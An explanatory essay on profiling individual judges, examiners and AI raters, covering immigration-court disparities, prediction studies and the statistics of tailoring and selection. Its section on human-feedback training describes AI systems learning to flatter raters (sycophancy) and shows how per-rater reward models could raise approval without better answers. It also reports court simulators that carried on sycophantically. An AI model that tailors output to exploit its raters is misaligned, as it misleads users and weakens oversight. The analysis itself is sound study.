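# Predictive profiling of individual judges and examiners, and what it implies for people who oversee AI

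## What does it mean to profile a judge, an examiner or a rater?

Judge profiling uses a particular judge's past decisions to predict how that judge will decide the next case. Lawyers used to rely on anecdote for this. Over roughly the past decade, companies such as Lex Machina, Gavelytics and Trellis have built software that searches court records in bulk and summarises a named judge's habits. *Data in the Court* (2022), an article in Harvard Law School's *The Practice*, describes this market. *Judging by the Numbers* (McGill and Salyzyn, 2021) calls the wider field judicial analytics and adopts a definition of profiling as "the monitoring and prediction of the behavior of judges".

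That definition also covers people outside the courts. Like a judge, a patent examiner, the official who decides whether an invention earns a patent, applies a rule to one file after another and leaves a record. So does a rater, who scores or compares the outputs of an AI system so that its developers can train or evaluate it. Here, "adjudicator" means anyone who decides a case or scores a piece of work under a rule.

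A profile is a statistical or written model of how one named or recognisable adjudicator tends to decide. The most common kind is a set of figures. According to McGill and Salyzyn, vendors offer data on how a judge tends to rule on a given type of motion, how long the judge takes, how often higher courts reverse the judge's decisions and which precedents the judge finds persuasive, usually beside a court average. Other profiles are written in prose. In *Judge AI*, the vendor OurFirm.ai advertises "reasoning profiles" for 99.6% of a bench of 1,118 federal judges and judicial officers. A profile can also be a trained model. *TIGER* (2026), a paper on generating research ideas to suit one researcher's taste, had two PhD researchers rate 2,000 ideas each and trained a separate scoring model on each person's ratings.

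A profile gives a party an advantage only if the adjudicator has idiosyncrasies, meaning stable tendencies that colleagues applying the same rule do not share. Colleagues can differ widely. McGill and Salyzyn describe a 2012 study by Sean Rehaag of 23,000 applications to Canada's Federal Court for permission to challenge refugee decisions. Individual judges' grant rates ranged from 1% to 77%.

A judge's raw approval or denial rate doesn't necessarily reflect the judge's own tendencies, though. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that David Kim, an American immigration judge, had approved more than 90% of his asylum-related cases for three years. Kim attributed this to following the law and to the fact that most of the people before him had lawyers, which improved their chances. TRAC, the nonprofit that compiles these figures, likewise cautions in *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the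 Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) that a judge's denial rate also reflects the types of case on the docket, the applicants' nationalities and current immigration policy. The cleanest remedy is random assignment of cases to adjudicators, because differences between the cases then tend to average out.

With trained models, one can also check whether a model of one rater predicts that rater better than a model of another rater does. *TIGER* ran this test with language models as the raters, and in two comparisons the matched model did better by 8 to 9 percentage points.

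### Four uses of a profile

People put profiles to four uses, and an argument that is decisive against one of them may not touch another.

Selection means steering a case towards a favourable adjudicator. In arbitration, where the parties hire a private decision-maker, this is ordinary and lawful. The Practice describes ArbiLex, a company that uses data to help clients choose an arbitrator, and Arbitrator Intelligence, a nonprofit with information on more than 800 arbitrators. Litigants in court usually cannot pick their judge, but they can often pick where to sue, and the law firm Orrick gives its lawyers analytics while they are still deciding. Choosing a court for the advantage it gives is called forum shopping, or judge shopping when the aim is to reach one particular judge.

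Tailoring means changing the argument to suit the adjudicator while the merits of the case stay the same. The legal-technology journalist Bob Ambrogi gave The Practice the example of a lawyer who knows that a judge finds one appeals court's rulings on intellectual property persuasive, and so builds the brief on them. Ambrogi thinks judges should not fear this, since a judge with long experience of trademark law does not want a lecture on it. He seems right about leaving out what the judge already knows, because that helps the judge to see the case. But his reason doesn't extend to choosing a framing because the judge has a weakness for it, which helps only the client.

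Pressure means that somebody with power over an adjudicator uses the adjudicator's record to reward or punish them. American immigration judges are exposed to it because, unlike federal judges, they have no protection against dismissal by the president. The Washington Examiner's *How Trump reshaped immigration court to crush asylum* reports that President Donald Trump has removed immigration judges with high grant rates. Documented's *Trump Admin Fired NYC Immigration Judges With the Highest Asylum Grant Rates* reports that the New York judges the administration fired on 1 December 2025 had granted asylum 85.5% of the time on average, more than 20 percentage points above the city's average before Trump took office.

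The judges who remain can also see those numbers. TRAC followed 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026. Three-quarters of them denied a larger share of cases in 2026 than in 2021, and the average rise was 33 percentage points. New policies and different caseloads may account for much of that rise, so it is only weak evidence that fear influenced the judges. But it shows that one judge's denial rate can change a lot in five years, so an old profile may mislead anyone who relies on it.

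In a public audit, outsiders compare adjudicators to check whether similar cases are treated alike. TRAC publishes a table that ranks the judges of each immigration court by denial rate. McGill and Salyzyn argue that this kind of transparency lets the public criticise the courts on better evidence and lets judges examine their own practice. They also mention a French tax lawyer who built his own tool and found that some judges rejected nearly every asylum claim while others in the same court rejected few. France's 2019 ban on judge profiling was officially meant to prevent pressure and strategic choice of court, but it also covers this kind of audit.

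It is hard to permit one use and prevent the rest, because the same table can serve them all. A researcher can search TRAC's ranking for unfairness, a lawyer for a friendlier court, and an official for judges to remove.

### Formalism and realism

The dispute stems from two old accounts of what judges do. According to *Rethinking Legal Realism* (Leiter, 1997), formalists hold that judges respond mainly to legal reasons such as statutes and precedents. The legal realists, a group of American lawyers and scholars of the 1920s and 1930s, held that judges respond mainly to the facts: they form a view of what would be fair and then find a rule to support it. The realist Jerome Frank summarized the conventional theory as rules times facts equals decision, and his own as the stimuli affecting the judge times the judge's personality equals decision. A formalist would therefore see a judge's idiosyncrasy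 as a fault that gives a party who exploits it an advantage without legal justification, while a realist like Frank would see it as part of how courts work and think that a lawyer who ignores it serves the client badly.

The legal realists' strongest argument is that people mostly litigate doubtful cases, where the legal reasons often justify more than one outcome, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism in Legal Philosophy* presents it. A possible reply is that reasons that allow two outcomes may still exclude a third, so legal rules constrain even a judge whose personality affects the decision.

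However, realism helps profilers less than one might expect. Frank himself thought prediction hopeless, because nobody could trace all the quirks of a judge's life history that go into a ruling. The realists who hoped to predict decisions, including Karl Llewellyn and Underhill Moore, relied on what judges have in common, such as professional training and familiarity with commercial custom. Felix Cohen, another of them, complained in 1935 that no publication showed judges' political, economic and professional backgrounds.

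Profiling an individual accepts Frank's premise but rejects his conclusion. It can do so because, as Leiter notes in a footnote, good prediction may be possible without any knowledge of causes. A long run of rulings might show a habit that nobody can explain. Whether it does is an empirical question, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the best social-science models of judicial decisions do only a little better than coin tosses.

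The legal scholar Christopher Markou raises an objection that better prediction would not answer. His abstract, which appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Markou on Judged in Advance* (2026), argues that once forecasts guide which cases people bring or settle, the forecast comes before the judgment, and managing expectations displaces giving reasons.

### How training on human feedback works

Raters do not settle disputes between parties. Their judgements matter because developers use them to shape how an AI system behaves, and the standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. It starts with a language model that has already learned to predict text from a huge body of writing, and that tends to reproduce the harmful parts of that writing along with the rest. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, sets out four steps from there:

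1. Raters compare or rank different outputs by some criterion, such as which is less harmful.
2. Where several raters judged the same output, developers pool their judgements, for instance by majority vote.
3. Developers use the results to train a reward model, a second model that can score any output, including outputs that no rater has seen.
4. The AI system produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.

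The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that human feedback is expensive, so a model replaces most of it. It adds that people assign scores inconsistently, so they compare two outputs instead.

A simple rule connects the comparisons to the scores. Let r(y) and r(z) be the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The modelled chance that a rater prefers y to z is then

1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))).

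Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being chosen, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that the rule uses only the difference between two scores. A score therefore means nothing on its own.

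This procedure does not distinguish between what raters favoured because of their instructions and what they favoured for their own reasons. If raters like flattery, the reward model can learn to score it highly. This is one way an AI system can become sycophantic, meaning that it tells people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy.

A reward model is already close to a profile. The main difference is that it usually models a pool of people, which blurs each person's idiosyncrasies. On Coyne's analysis, whether developers should want this blurring depends on the purpose of a rater's judgement. If raters only extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, a rater who departs from the designers is making a mistake, and the designers may overrule it. If raters supply evidence, an unusual verdict on a question of fact is probably an error, but an unusual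 verdict in a survey of community standards is part of the data. If raters have authority as representatives of the public, developers have no reason to expect them to agree.

### What knowing the adjudicator is worth

Suppose a party can make one of several arguments, and let p(a, j) be the chance that argument a succeeds before adjudicator j. Each adjudicator is equally likely to get the case. A party who knows nothing about j does best with the argument that has the highest average chance. A party who knows j, and has a good profile, can use the best argument for that particular adjudicator. The difference between them is the tailoring gain:

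Tailoring gain = mean over j of [max over a of p(a, j)] − max over a of [mean over j of p(a, j)]

A party who can also choose the adjudicator will go wherever the tailored chance is highest. That adds the selection gain:

Selection gain = max over j of [max over a of p(a, j)] − mean over j of [max over a of p(a, j)]

Suppose there are two judges and two arguments, a textual one based on a statute's wording and a policy one based on its consequences.

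| | Judge A | Judge B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual argument | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Policy argument | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Best argument for that judge | 70% | 60% | 65% |

A lawyer who does not know the judge wins half the time with either argument. A lawyer who knows the judge argues from the text before Judge A and from policy before Judge B, and wins 65% of the time, a tailoring gain of 15 percentage points. A lawyer who can get every case in front of Judge A wins 70% of the time, a selection gain of 5 more points. The merits are the same in all three situations, because the facts, the law and the client do not change.

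If the judges decide alike, p(a, j) is the same for every j and both gains are zero. Suppose instead that B accepts the textual argument 30% of the time and the policy argument only 20%. B is harsher than A, but both prefer the textual argument, so the tailoring gain is zero and the selection gain rises to 20 points. Now suppose that B mirrors A, accepting the textual argument 40% of the time and the policy argument 70%. The tailoring gain is then 15 points and the selection gain is zero. Roughly, the selection gain comes from differences in how lenient judges are, and the tailoring gain from differences in which arguments they prefer. Random assignment removes only the selection gain, since a lawyer who learns the judge's name after the draw can still tailor the argument.

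Both formulas assume a perfect profile. In the original example, a lawyer who picks the wrong argument wins 40% of the time before A and 30% before B, or 35% on average. If a profile identifies the right argument with probability c for either judge, the lawyer's chance of winning is (35 + 30c)%. With a profile that is right 80% of the time, that chance is 59%. With one that is right half the time, it is 50%, no better than with no profile.

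The same arithmetic applies to raters if a stands for a style of answer and p(a, j) for the chance that rater j approves of it. Training against a pooled reward model roughly means searching for the style with the highest average approval, and that average is the quantity subtracted in the tailoring gain. A separate reward model for each rater, of the kind built for *TIGER*, lets a system aim for each rater's favourite style instead. With the two-judge numbers, this would raise approval by 15 points, even if the answers were no more accurate.

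## How much depends on who decides, and how well can that person be predicted?

The gains from tailoring and selection depend on how much adjudicators differ. Patent examiners vary too, but some of the fullest figures come from American immigration courts, where several hundred judges apply the same asylum law. Applicants must convince the judge that they would face persecution over their race, religion, nationality, social group or political opinion. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) compared how often different officials granted such claims. According to *Oh, to Be Chinese in Orlando*, Reason magazine's report on the study, immigration judges granted asylum to 40% of applicants nationally, 54% in San Francisco and 12% in Atlanta between January 2000 and August 2004.

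Some of the gap between cities may come from who applies there. Chinese applicants, for example, did better than Haitians. Comparisons within one court are better evidence of a judge's influence, because a clerk assigns the cases at random. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues argue that this assignment is often the most important moment in the case.

The study also related grant rates to the judges' backgrounds. *Asylum grant rates by judge's gender and previous work experience* (Pickens, 2019) charts the results. Women granted asylum 54% of the time and men 37%. Among judges who had worked for a non-governmental organisation, women granted it 64% of the time and men 43%. These gaps are large, but they are between group averages, which make a poor profile of any one judge. The averages also combine different courts, so if more of the women sat in San Francisco than in Atlanta, part of the gap would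 come from differences between those courts.

Recent figures for individual judges are more extreme. TRAC's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024) compares judges who decided at least 100 asylum cases in fiscal years 2019 to 2024. These are five of its courts:

| Immigration court | Judges | Lowest denial rate | Highest denial rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 50 | 1.3% | 91.6% |
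| New York | 79 | 3.2% | 92.6% |
| El Paso | 5 | 14.7% | 81.0% |
| Tucson | 5 | 55.6% | 71.7% |
| Batavia, New York | 2 | 80.0% | 82.1% |

Asylum decisions have long varied widely between judges in the same city. In 2007, New York judges' denial rates ranged from 9.5% to 91.6%. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) reports that San Francisco judges granted between 4.8% and 97.1% of claims.

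Chance alone cannot produce gaps this large. If 50 judges each decided 100 claims and each had a true grant rate of 50%, a judge's observed rate would typically differ from 50% by about 5 percentage points. The highest and lowest of the 50 observed rates would usually be about 22 points apart, compared with 90 points in San Francisco.

### What random assignment adds

A second innocent explanation is case mix: some judges get stronger cases than others. Suppose two judges apply the same standard, and both grant 70% of claims from people with lawyers and 20% of claims from people without. If four-fifths of Judge A's applicants have lawyers, A grants 60% of claims. If one-fifth of Judge B's applicants do, B grants 30%. A would look twice as generous as B in a table of grant rates, even though any given applicant would have the same chance before either judge.

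Random assignment evens out such differences, including unrecorded ones that no statistical adjustment could correct for, such as how well applicants tell their stories. TRAC therefore treats differences between judges' rates within a court as evidence about the judges, and differences between courts as much weaker evidence. TRAC cautions that the comparison holds only as far as the courts assign cases at random, as the agency that runs them says they do. Some judges now have specialised dockets, and their rates may differ from their colleagues' for that reason alone.

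Even perfect random assignment doesn't show which judge is right. A judge who denies 90% of claims may be applying the law too strictly, or their colleagues may be applying it too loosely. A grant rate also measures only leniency, so it helps with selecting a judge but hardly at all with tailoring a case to one.

The comparison is harder without random assignment, as the Canadian evidence shows. Sean Rehaag, who did the Federal Court study mentioned earlier, also publishes yearly figures for the Immigration and Refugee Board, the tribunal that decides refugee claims. Rehaag (2012) found that in 2011 one member granted none of 127 claims and another granted 98% of 799. *2012 Refugee Claim Data and IRB Member Recognition Rates* (Rehaag, 2013) reports rates from 1.3% to 100%, and again uses as examples the two members he had singled out for very low rates in 2011.

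That consistency makes luck a very unlikely explanation. If each of those 127 claims had even a one in ten chance of deserving to succeed, a member who decided them all correctly would have about a 1 in 650,000 chance of refusing every one. But the consistency could still come from case mix, since a member who gets the same kind of case every year will also have a consistent record. Rehaag notes that some members specialise in particular types of case and that some received many expedited cases.

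Differences in case mix still make members' grant rates hard to compare. In 2025 the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada finalised 11,700 of its 78,000 cases on paper, without a full hearing, according to its *Standing Committee on Citizenship and Immigration (CIMM)* (2026). It reserves that route for claims that raise no security issue, and a member can still send a doubtful file to a hearing. A member who decides many of these files could therefore have a very high grant rate without being lenient. Rehaag's *2024 Refugee Claim Data and IRB Member Recognition Rates* (2025) again reports "vast disparities" between decision-makers. The extremes seem too wide and too persistent for case mix to explain fully, but the Canadian figures can't show how much of the gap is due to it.

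Courts don't always assign cases as they should, either. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) describes a study in which Claire Barale, Michael Rovatsos and Nehal Bhuta compared three high-granting asylum judges with three low-granting ones. Minors and LGBTQ applicants were disproportionately assigned to the low-granting judges. When the high-granting judges heard claims from these groups, outcomes improved by 20% for minors and 54% for LGBTQ applicants. Zambrano concludes that the outcome depends less on the merits than on the luck of the assignment. That conclusion is too strong, because if assignment was not random, the claims that reached the high-granting judges may also have been stronger.

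### Why short records mislead

Random assignment evens out the differences between judges' caseloads only when each judge has enough cases. In a court that grants half of all requests, a judge whose true grant rate is 50% will still grant at least 8 out of 10 about 5% of the time. If the court has 50 such judges, two or three would have a record like that after ten cases. A lawyer looking for a lenient judge would pick them, because the obvious estimate of their grant rate would be 80% or more.

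The standard correction blends the judge's record with the court's average:

Estimated rate = (g + k × m) / (n + k)

Here g is the number of grants in n cases, m is the court's average grant rate, and k is the weight of that average, counted in cases. The average serves as a starting assumption, which statisticians call the prior. Suppose a judge has granted 8 of 10 cases and the court's average is 50%. A prior with a weight of 20 cases adds 20 imaginary cases to the judge's record, half of them grants. The estimate becomes (8 + 10) / (10 + 20) = 18/30, or 60%.

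As real cases accumulate, the prior matters less. A judge with 80 grants in 100 cases gets an estimate of 75%, and one with 800 in 1,000 gets 79%.

The more the true grant rates of a court's judges differ, the smaller k should be and the more informative a short record is. A prior worth 20 cases suits a court where judges' true rates typically lie about 11 points from the average. If they typically lie 25 points away, as they might in a court as divided as San Francisco's, the prior is worth only about 3 cases, and the estimate for the judge with 8 grants out of 10 is 73%.

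TRAC publishes no report on a judge who has decided fewer than 100 asylum claims. Someone using a commercial profile can easily rely on fewer cases than that without noticing. A judge may have ruled on 400 motions, but only six may remain once a lawyer filters by type of motion, industry and size of the opposing law firm.

A long record can be out of date. TRAC reports that one immigration judge denied 78.4% of 287 asylum claims from October 2020 to June 2026, compared with 62.9% for judges nationally. With that many cases, using a 20-case prior to pull the estimate toward the national rate lowers it only to 77.4%. But TRAC also found that the national denial rate for June 2026 alone was 94.1%, so the judge's multi-year average is a poor guide to what an applicant would face that summer. Many judges have no long record at all. Of the 743 who decided asylum cases in fiscal year 2026, only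 322 had been serving before President Trump returned to office.

### From counting cases to modelling them

A count like TRAC's gives every applicant before the same judge the same forecast. More elaborate tools also base the forecast on the case. A developer describes each past case by features such as the type of claim, the parties and the lower court, and a program searches for combinations of features that went with each outcome.

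A classification tree is a simple model that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. A random forest builds many such trees, each from a different random part of the data, and uses their most common prediction. Political scientists have tried both on the US Supreme Court, for which legal experts have coded hundreds of variables per case. According to the literature review in Zambrano, Theodore Ruger and colleagues (2004) reached 75% accuracy with a classification tree and 696 cases. Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman (2017) applied a random forest to about 28,000 cases and reached 70%.

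Both results are well above a coin toss, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses as its comparison for such models, but the base rate is a harder test. The base rate is the share of cases a forecaster gets right by always predicting the most common outcome. It is high here because the Supreme Court chooses its own cases and mostly takes those where it sees a plausible reason to reverse. Always predicting a reversal is right 63% of the time, and always predicting a win for the party that brought the appeal is right nearly 68% of the time. The 2017 model beats these two rules by 7 and 2 points, and the 2004 model beats them by 12 and 7. A crowd of people in a forecasting game did better, getting 81% of 450 cases right.

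Predictions can be more accurate when they use information that a lawyer preparing an argument would not have. *DRAssist* (2025) describes work by Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, who ignored the content of the cases and predicted each justice's vote from the votes of the other eight. They got 83% right, which is good evidence that justices vote in stable patterns.

Models can also use facts about the judge. In 2020, Masha Medvedeva, Michel Vols and Martijn Wieling predicted rulings of the European Court of Human Rights using only the surnames of the judges on the case. Zambrano reports an accuracy of 65%. The dataset was half wins and half losses, so always predicting the same outcome would score 50%. Some of the 15-point gain may again be due to case mix, because the names can also reveal which section of the court heard the case and when.

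In *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions*, Sagun, Şirin and Chen used machine learning to predict American asylum judges' final decisions, and they regard this predictability as a possible injustice in itself. If a model can predict the result before the hearing, the hearing may change little. Whether that is unfair depends on what the prediction is based on. An applicant's nationality is legitimately relevant, because some countries are far more dangerous than others, and a claim may be strong from the day it is filed. The judge's identity is not legitimately relevant, so an early prediction is troubling to the extent that it changes with the judge.

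### Forecasting a ruling or finding it in the text

Many models work from the text of a judgment instead of a list of features, and some of them score very high. Octavia-Maria Sulea and colleagues reached 98.6% in 2017 on rulings of France's highest civil and criminal court, the Cour de cassation. Zambrano's plausible explanation is that the court's wording reveals the outcome. When the court rejects an appeal, it customarily introduces the losing argument with the words "alors selon le moyen que", but when it overturns the lower ruling, it writes only "alors que". A program can therefore predict the outcome from the wording alone.

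Medvedeva and Pauline McBride proposed in 2023 that researchers distinguish three tasks. Outcome identification means finding the result in a text that states it. Outcome categorisation means classifying finished judgments by result, using only the parts of the text that don't state it. Forecasting means predicting a judge's decision from material that existed before the decision. Only forecasting is useful to a litigant, and it is much harder than the other two.

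A judgment can hint at its outcome even after the sentence announcing the verdict is removed, so predicting the outcome from that text doesn't test forecasting. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), a study of the UK's employment tribunals, points out that judges may select and present the facts in light of the outcome. For example, a judge who is about to rule against an employee has reason to emphasize the employee's lateness. Researchers mostly use judgments anyway, because they can rarely get claim forms and case files. When some researchers obtained pre-judgment documents from the European Court of Human Rights, predictions were less successful.

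### Zambrano's models of single judges

Most prediction research treats judges as interchangeable, and few studies test individual profiles as directly as Zambrano's. Zambrano trained a separate model for each of 13 French appeal judges and tested whether it predicted that judge's decisions better than a general model did.

The data were 18,937 rulings, one per child, from 10,306 cases on where children should live after their parents separate. The court chose the mother's home in 67% of rulings, the father's in 22% and shared residence in 10%. Zambrano picked this field because French law gives judges unusual freedom in it. The Civil Code lists considerations but doesn't rank them. The results may therefore overstate how much a judge's identity matters in more tightly regulated fields.

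The study proceeded in four steps:

1. A language model, Llama 3.3, read each judgment and extracted the outcome and a list of facts, such as what each parent requested, what the child preferred, whether either parent had a history of abuse, and who lived near the school.
2. Zambrano replaced the judges' names with random French words, to comply with France's ban on judge profiling, and set aside the 13 presiding judges with more than 300 rulings each.
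3. Zambrano trained one model on each of these judges, with 308 to 824 rulings apiece, and a general model on 11,975 rulings by everyone else.
4. A fifth of each group's rulings stayed out of training and served as the test.

Each of three standard methods was run twice, with different settings for balancing the classes. The best single-judge model had an F1 score of 92.85%, compared with 82.63% for the best general model, even though the general model was trained on 15 to 39 times as many rulings.

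F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of some outcome that are correct. Recall is the share of the real instances of that outcome that the model finds. F1 is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is high only if both are high. Zambrano computes it for each of the three outcomes and takes the plain average.

The highest score was for a judge with the pseudonym Orillon, for whom the model predicted 60 of 63 test rulings correctly. It mislabelled 3 of the 41 rulings for the mother as shared residence, and got all 15 rulings for the father and all 7 for shared residence right.

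| Outcome | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 38/38 = 100% | 38/41 = 93% | 96% |
| Father | 15/15 = 100% | 15/15 = 100% | 100% |
| Shared | 7/10 = 70% | 7/7 = 100% | 82% |
| Average | | | 92.85% |

The models clearly learned more than which outcome is most common. Always answering "mother" would be right for 65% of Orillon's rulings, but its average F1 score across the three outcomes would be only 26%. It would score 79% on "mother" and zero on the other two.

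The lopsidedness also makes Orillon's score depend heavily on a few cases. Seven rulings on shared residence determine a third of it. If the model had mistaken one of them for a ruling in the mother's favour, the score would have fallen from 92.85% to 90%. With the other balancing setting, the same method scored 86.54% on the same judge. The 92.85% is also the highest of 78 single-judge results (13 judges, three methods, two settings), so luck probably contributed.

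The comparison with 82.63% is also uneven. That score comes from a different method, and from a test on other judges' cases. Zambrano's cross-comparisons are fairer, because they run both models on the same judge's cases. These are the averages over the 13 judges:

| Method | Single-judge models | General model, same cases | Judges better predicted by their own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.6% | 79.2% | 13 of 13 |
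| Boosted trees | 81.7% | 78.8% | 9 of 13 |
| Support vector classifier | 83.3% | 77.5% | 9 of 13 |

Knowing the judge therefore improves prediction by roughly 3 to 6 points here, not 10. Orillon is still a poor example of this gain, because in the fair comparison using the record-setting method, the general model scored 88.59% on Orillon's cases and Orillon's own model scored 86.54%.

Three to six points would still be a real advantage, particularly for models with so little data, but several features of the design may have inflated it.

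One problem is that siblings may have been split between the training and test data. The 63 test rulings are a fifth of Orillon's 311 rulings, which suggests that Zambrano split the data by child, not by case. There were about two rulings per case, and siblings usually share both the facts and the outcome. If one sibling was in the training data and another in the test data, the judge's own model had probably already been trained on the same facts and outcome. The general model did not have this advantage, because it was never trained on these judges' cases.

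Another difficulty is that the facts come from judgments the judges wrote after deciding. Zambrano argues that the features are neutral and that a lawyer would realistically know them beforehand. That is fair for the parents' requests, but less convincing for entries such as whether a parent is fit or "invested with" the child, which can reflect the judge's own assessment. When Zambrano tested removing groups of features, scores fell by up to 30 points without the requests and the child's preferences, but removing parental behaviour made little difference, so the suspect entries contributed little to the predictions. However, facts about jobs and housing mattered for some judges, and a judge may mention a father's spare bedroom mainly when ruling for the father. A single-judge model could learn that drafting habit and appear to have learned how the judge decides.

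Nobody checked the extracted facts against human readings, but Zambrano checked the outcomes and found that the language model, with the prompt used in the study, got about 96% of the appeal results right. With labels this accurate, 95% is about the highest accuracy anyone can measure for a model tested against them.

The choice of judges also limits the result. The 13 are about 1% of the judges in the data and by far the most prolific, so a profile of any other judge would be based on a much shorter record. Each of the 13 also worked mainly in one or two cities, so a judge's model may have learned the local population or the habits of the local court. The evidence on local habits is mixed. In Lyon, a random forest trained on Orillon's cases scored 83% on those of a colleague, Gargote. Gargote's own model scored 86% and the general model 77%, so most of the benefit carried over. But Gargote's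 model did slightly worse than the general model on Orillon's cases.

Zambrano also claims that the patterns don't transfer from judge to judge. Mostly they transfer badly, but there are large exceptions. A random forest trained on the cases of a judge in Besançon scored 92% on those of a judge in Réunion, while the model trained on the Réunion judge's own cases scored 85%. With 72 test rulings, that difference may be due to chance, in which case chance can move these scores by more than the effect Zambrano set out to find.

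Based on the study, individual profiles probably improve prediction somewhat in a field with wide discretion. A firmer test would split the data by case and by date, use documents from before the ruling, and compare two general models that differ only in whether they are given the judge's name.

### Language models that imitate a judge

A newer approach is to ask a language model to play the judge. In *Judge AI*, a research paper unrelated to the vendor material of that name, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. They varied whether the lower court had followed precedent and whether the defendant came across as sympathetic. The human judges responded to sympathy, which is legally irrelevant. GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of sympathy, as law students had done. The follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*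 (2026), found the same behavior in other leading models. A model with no information about a particular judge may therefore miss the departures from the rule that a profile is meant to capture.

Researchers therefore add a profile of the judge to the model's instructions. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) scores each of a Supreme Court justice's opinions −1, 0 or +1 on 14 tendencies and combines the scores into a profile. A language model then predicts the justice's answer to the key question in a new case, once with the profile and once without. The history-based profile uses only opinions from before the date of the new case, which rules out one common way for the answer to leak in. The paper also tests profiles made from human labels of the same opinion the model is predicting. Those predictions are not forecasts, but they can show how much a profile might help under ideal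 conditions.

Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, built simulators that imitate the questions named Supreme Court justices ask, rather than how they vote. They wanted to help lawyers who can't afford to hire former judges rehearse. They tested the simulators on 62 cases from the first half of 2024. Each simulator received the facts, the conversation so far and the name of the justice who spoke next, and had to produce that justice's question. Some versions also received a description of the justice's philosophy and political leaning, or could look up past votes.

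Human readers often found the models' questions realistic. The researchers tested whether realism was enough by altering the lawyer's last statement so that the lawyer broke courtroom decorum, provoked the justice politically or suddenly argued for the other side. A real justice would object, but some models carried on as if nothing had happened, which the researchers classify as sycophancy. The models also asked too narrow a range of questions. A lawyer who rehearses against such a simulator may go into the real argument overconfident.

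In the paper's abstract, the researchers call the simulators' coverage of the issues that justices raised high, but in Princeton CITP's *Facts & Fictions* (2026), a blog post about the research, they report that even the best model covered at most 41% of those issues. The paper uses both a strict measure, which requires a question to address every part of an issue, and a loose one, which accepts any part, and this may explain the difference. Neither measure tests how well a profile predicts an individual justice, because both use one list of issues for the whole bench. A simulated justice therefore gets credit for a question that only a colleague would have asked.

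### Pre/Dicta's 85%

Commercial vendors make bolder claims than most researchers. Pre/Dicta, a New York company, predicts how judges will rule on motions to dismiss, which are defendants' requests to throw out a case at the start. Its chief executive, Dan Rabinowitz, claimed 86% accuracy in Axios' *AI tells lawyers how judges are likely to rule* (2023). A later article in LawNext, a legal-technology publication, gives the company's figure as 85%.

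The company trained its models on 15 million past federal cases, with 50 to 100 data points for each. These include the judge's education, political affiliation and net worth, along with details of the parties and their law firms. The models make little use of legal arguments. Rabinowitz describes the method as a search for "doppelganger" cases, which have a similar combination of parties, lawyers and judge. The search covers the whole federal docket, not only the named judge's rulings. Much of the forecast may therefore come from what the judge shares with other judges, or from who the parties are, and only part of it from what is distinctive about the judge.

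Whether 85% is impressive depends on the base rate, which LawNext's article does not give. This is how much an accuracy of 85% would add at different base rates:

| Share of motions with the commonest outcome | Errors from always predicting that outcome | Share of those errors that 85% accuracy removes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 70% |
| 60% | 40% | 63% |
| 70% | 30% | 50% |
| 80% | 20% | 25% |
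| 85% | 15% | none |

Asylum decisions can often be predicted from the base rate alone, without knowing who the judge is. In June 2026, someone who predicted a denial in every American asylum case would have been right 94% of the time. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Accepting Asylum Claims Without a Hearing* reports that Canada's overall acceptance rate has risen to about 80%. Predicting acceptance in every Canadian case would therefore be almost as accurate as Pre/Dicta claims to be on the motions it predicts.

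A buyer would also want to know whether Pre/Dicta tested its model on rulings made after those it was trained on, and how it scores a motion that the judge grants in part. Even if the answers were good, the 85% accuracy figure would be for the whole system, not the judge's profile alone. LawNext reports that users can swap one judge for another while keeping the rest of the case the same. The company could run a similar test on thousands of decided motions, predicting each one with and without the judge's details, to measure how much the profile improves accuracy.

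## What do lawyers and patent applicants do with a profile?

A forecast helps a client only if the lawyer can act on it. For example, a lawyer who is defending a company in a contract dispute in an American federal court and already knows the judge's name could research that judge with two widely used tools from the legal publisher LexisNexis. Lex Machina compiles what happened in more than ten million past cases before over 8,000 judges, according to LexisNexis' *Lex Machina Legal Analytics Software*. Context analyses the wording of judges' opinions.

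The lawyer must first decide whether to settle. Lex Machina supplies data on damages, timelines and outcomes in similar cases, and the judge's record can change what a settlement is worth. Suppose going to trial would cost the company $1 million on average, allowing for the chance of winning. Before trial, the company can file a motion for summary judgment, a ruling that ends the case without a trial. If judges in this court grant half of these motions, the company should expect to pay $500,000, leaving legal fees aside. If this judge grants only 30% of them, the expected payment is $700,000, and an offer to settle for $600,000 is worth taking.

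But suppose the 30% comes from three grants in ten motions. Using a 20-case prior to correct for the short record raises the estimated grant rate to 43%. The expected payment then falls to about $570,000, which makes the same offer a bad deal. In Daily Journal's *Lawyers embrace litigation analytics but still rely on human judgment* (2026), Los Angeles litigator Nathaniel Haas similarly warns about grant rates based on a handful of cases, or on cases unlike the client's.

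If the company fights on, the lawyer has to choose which motions to file. Context shows how often the judge grants or denies each of 100 types of motion, according to LexisNexis' *Context Judge Analytics* (2019). These rates also depend on what other lawyers choose to file. If lawyers stop bringing weak motions to a judge with a strict reputation, that judge's grant rate will rise even though the judge has not changed.

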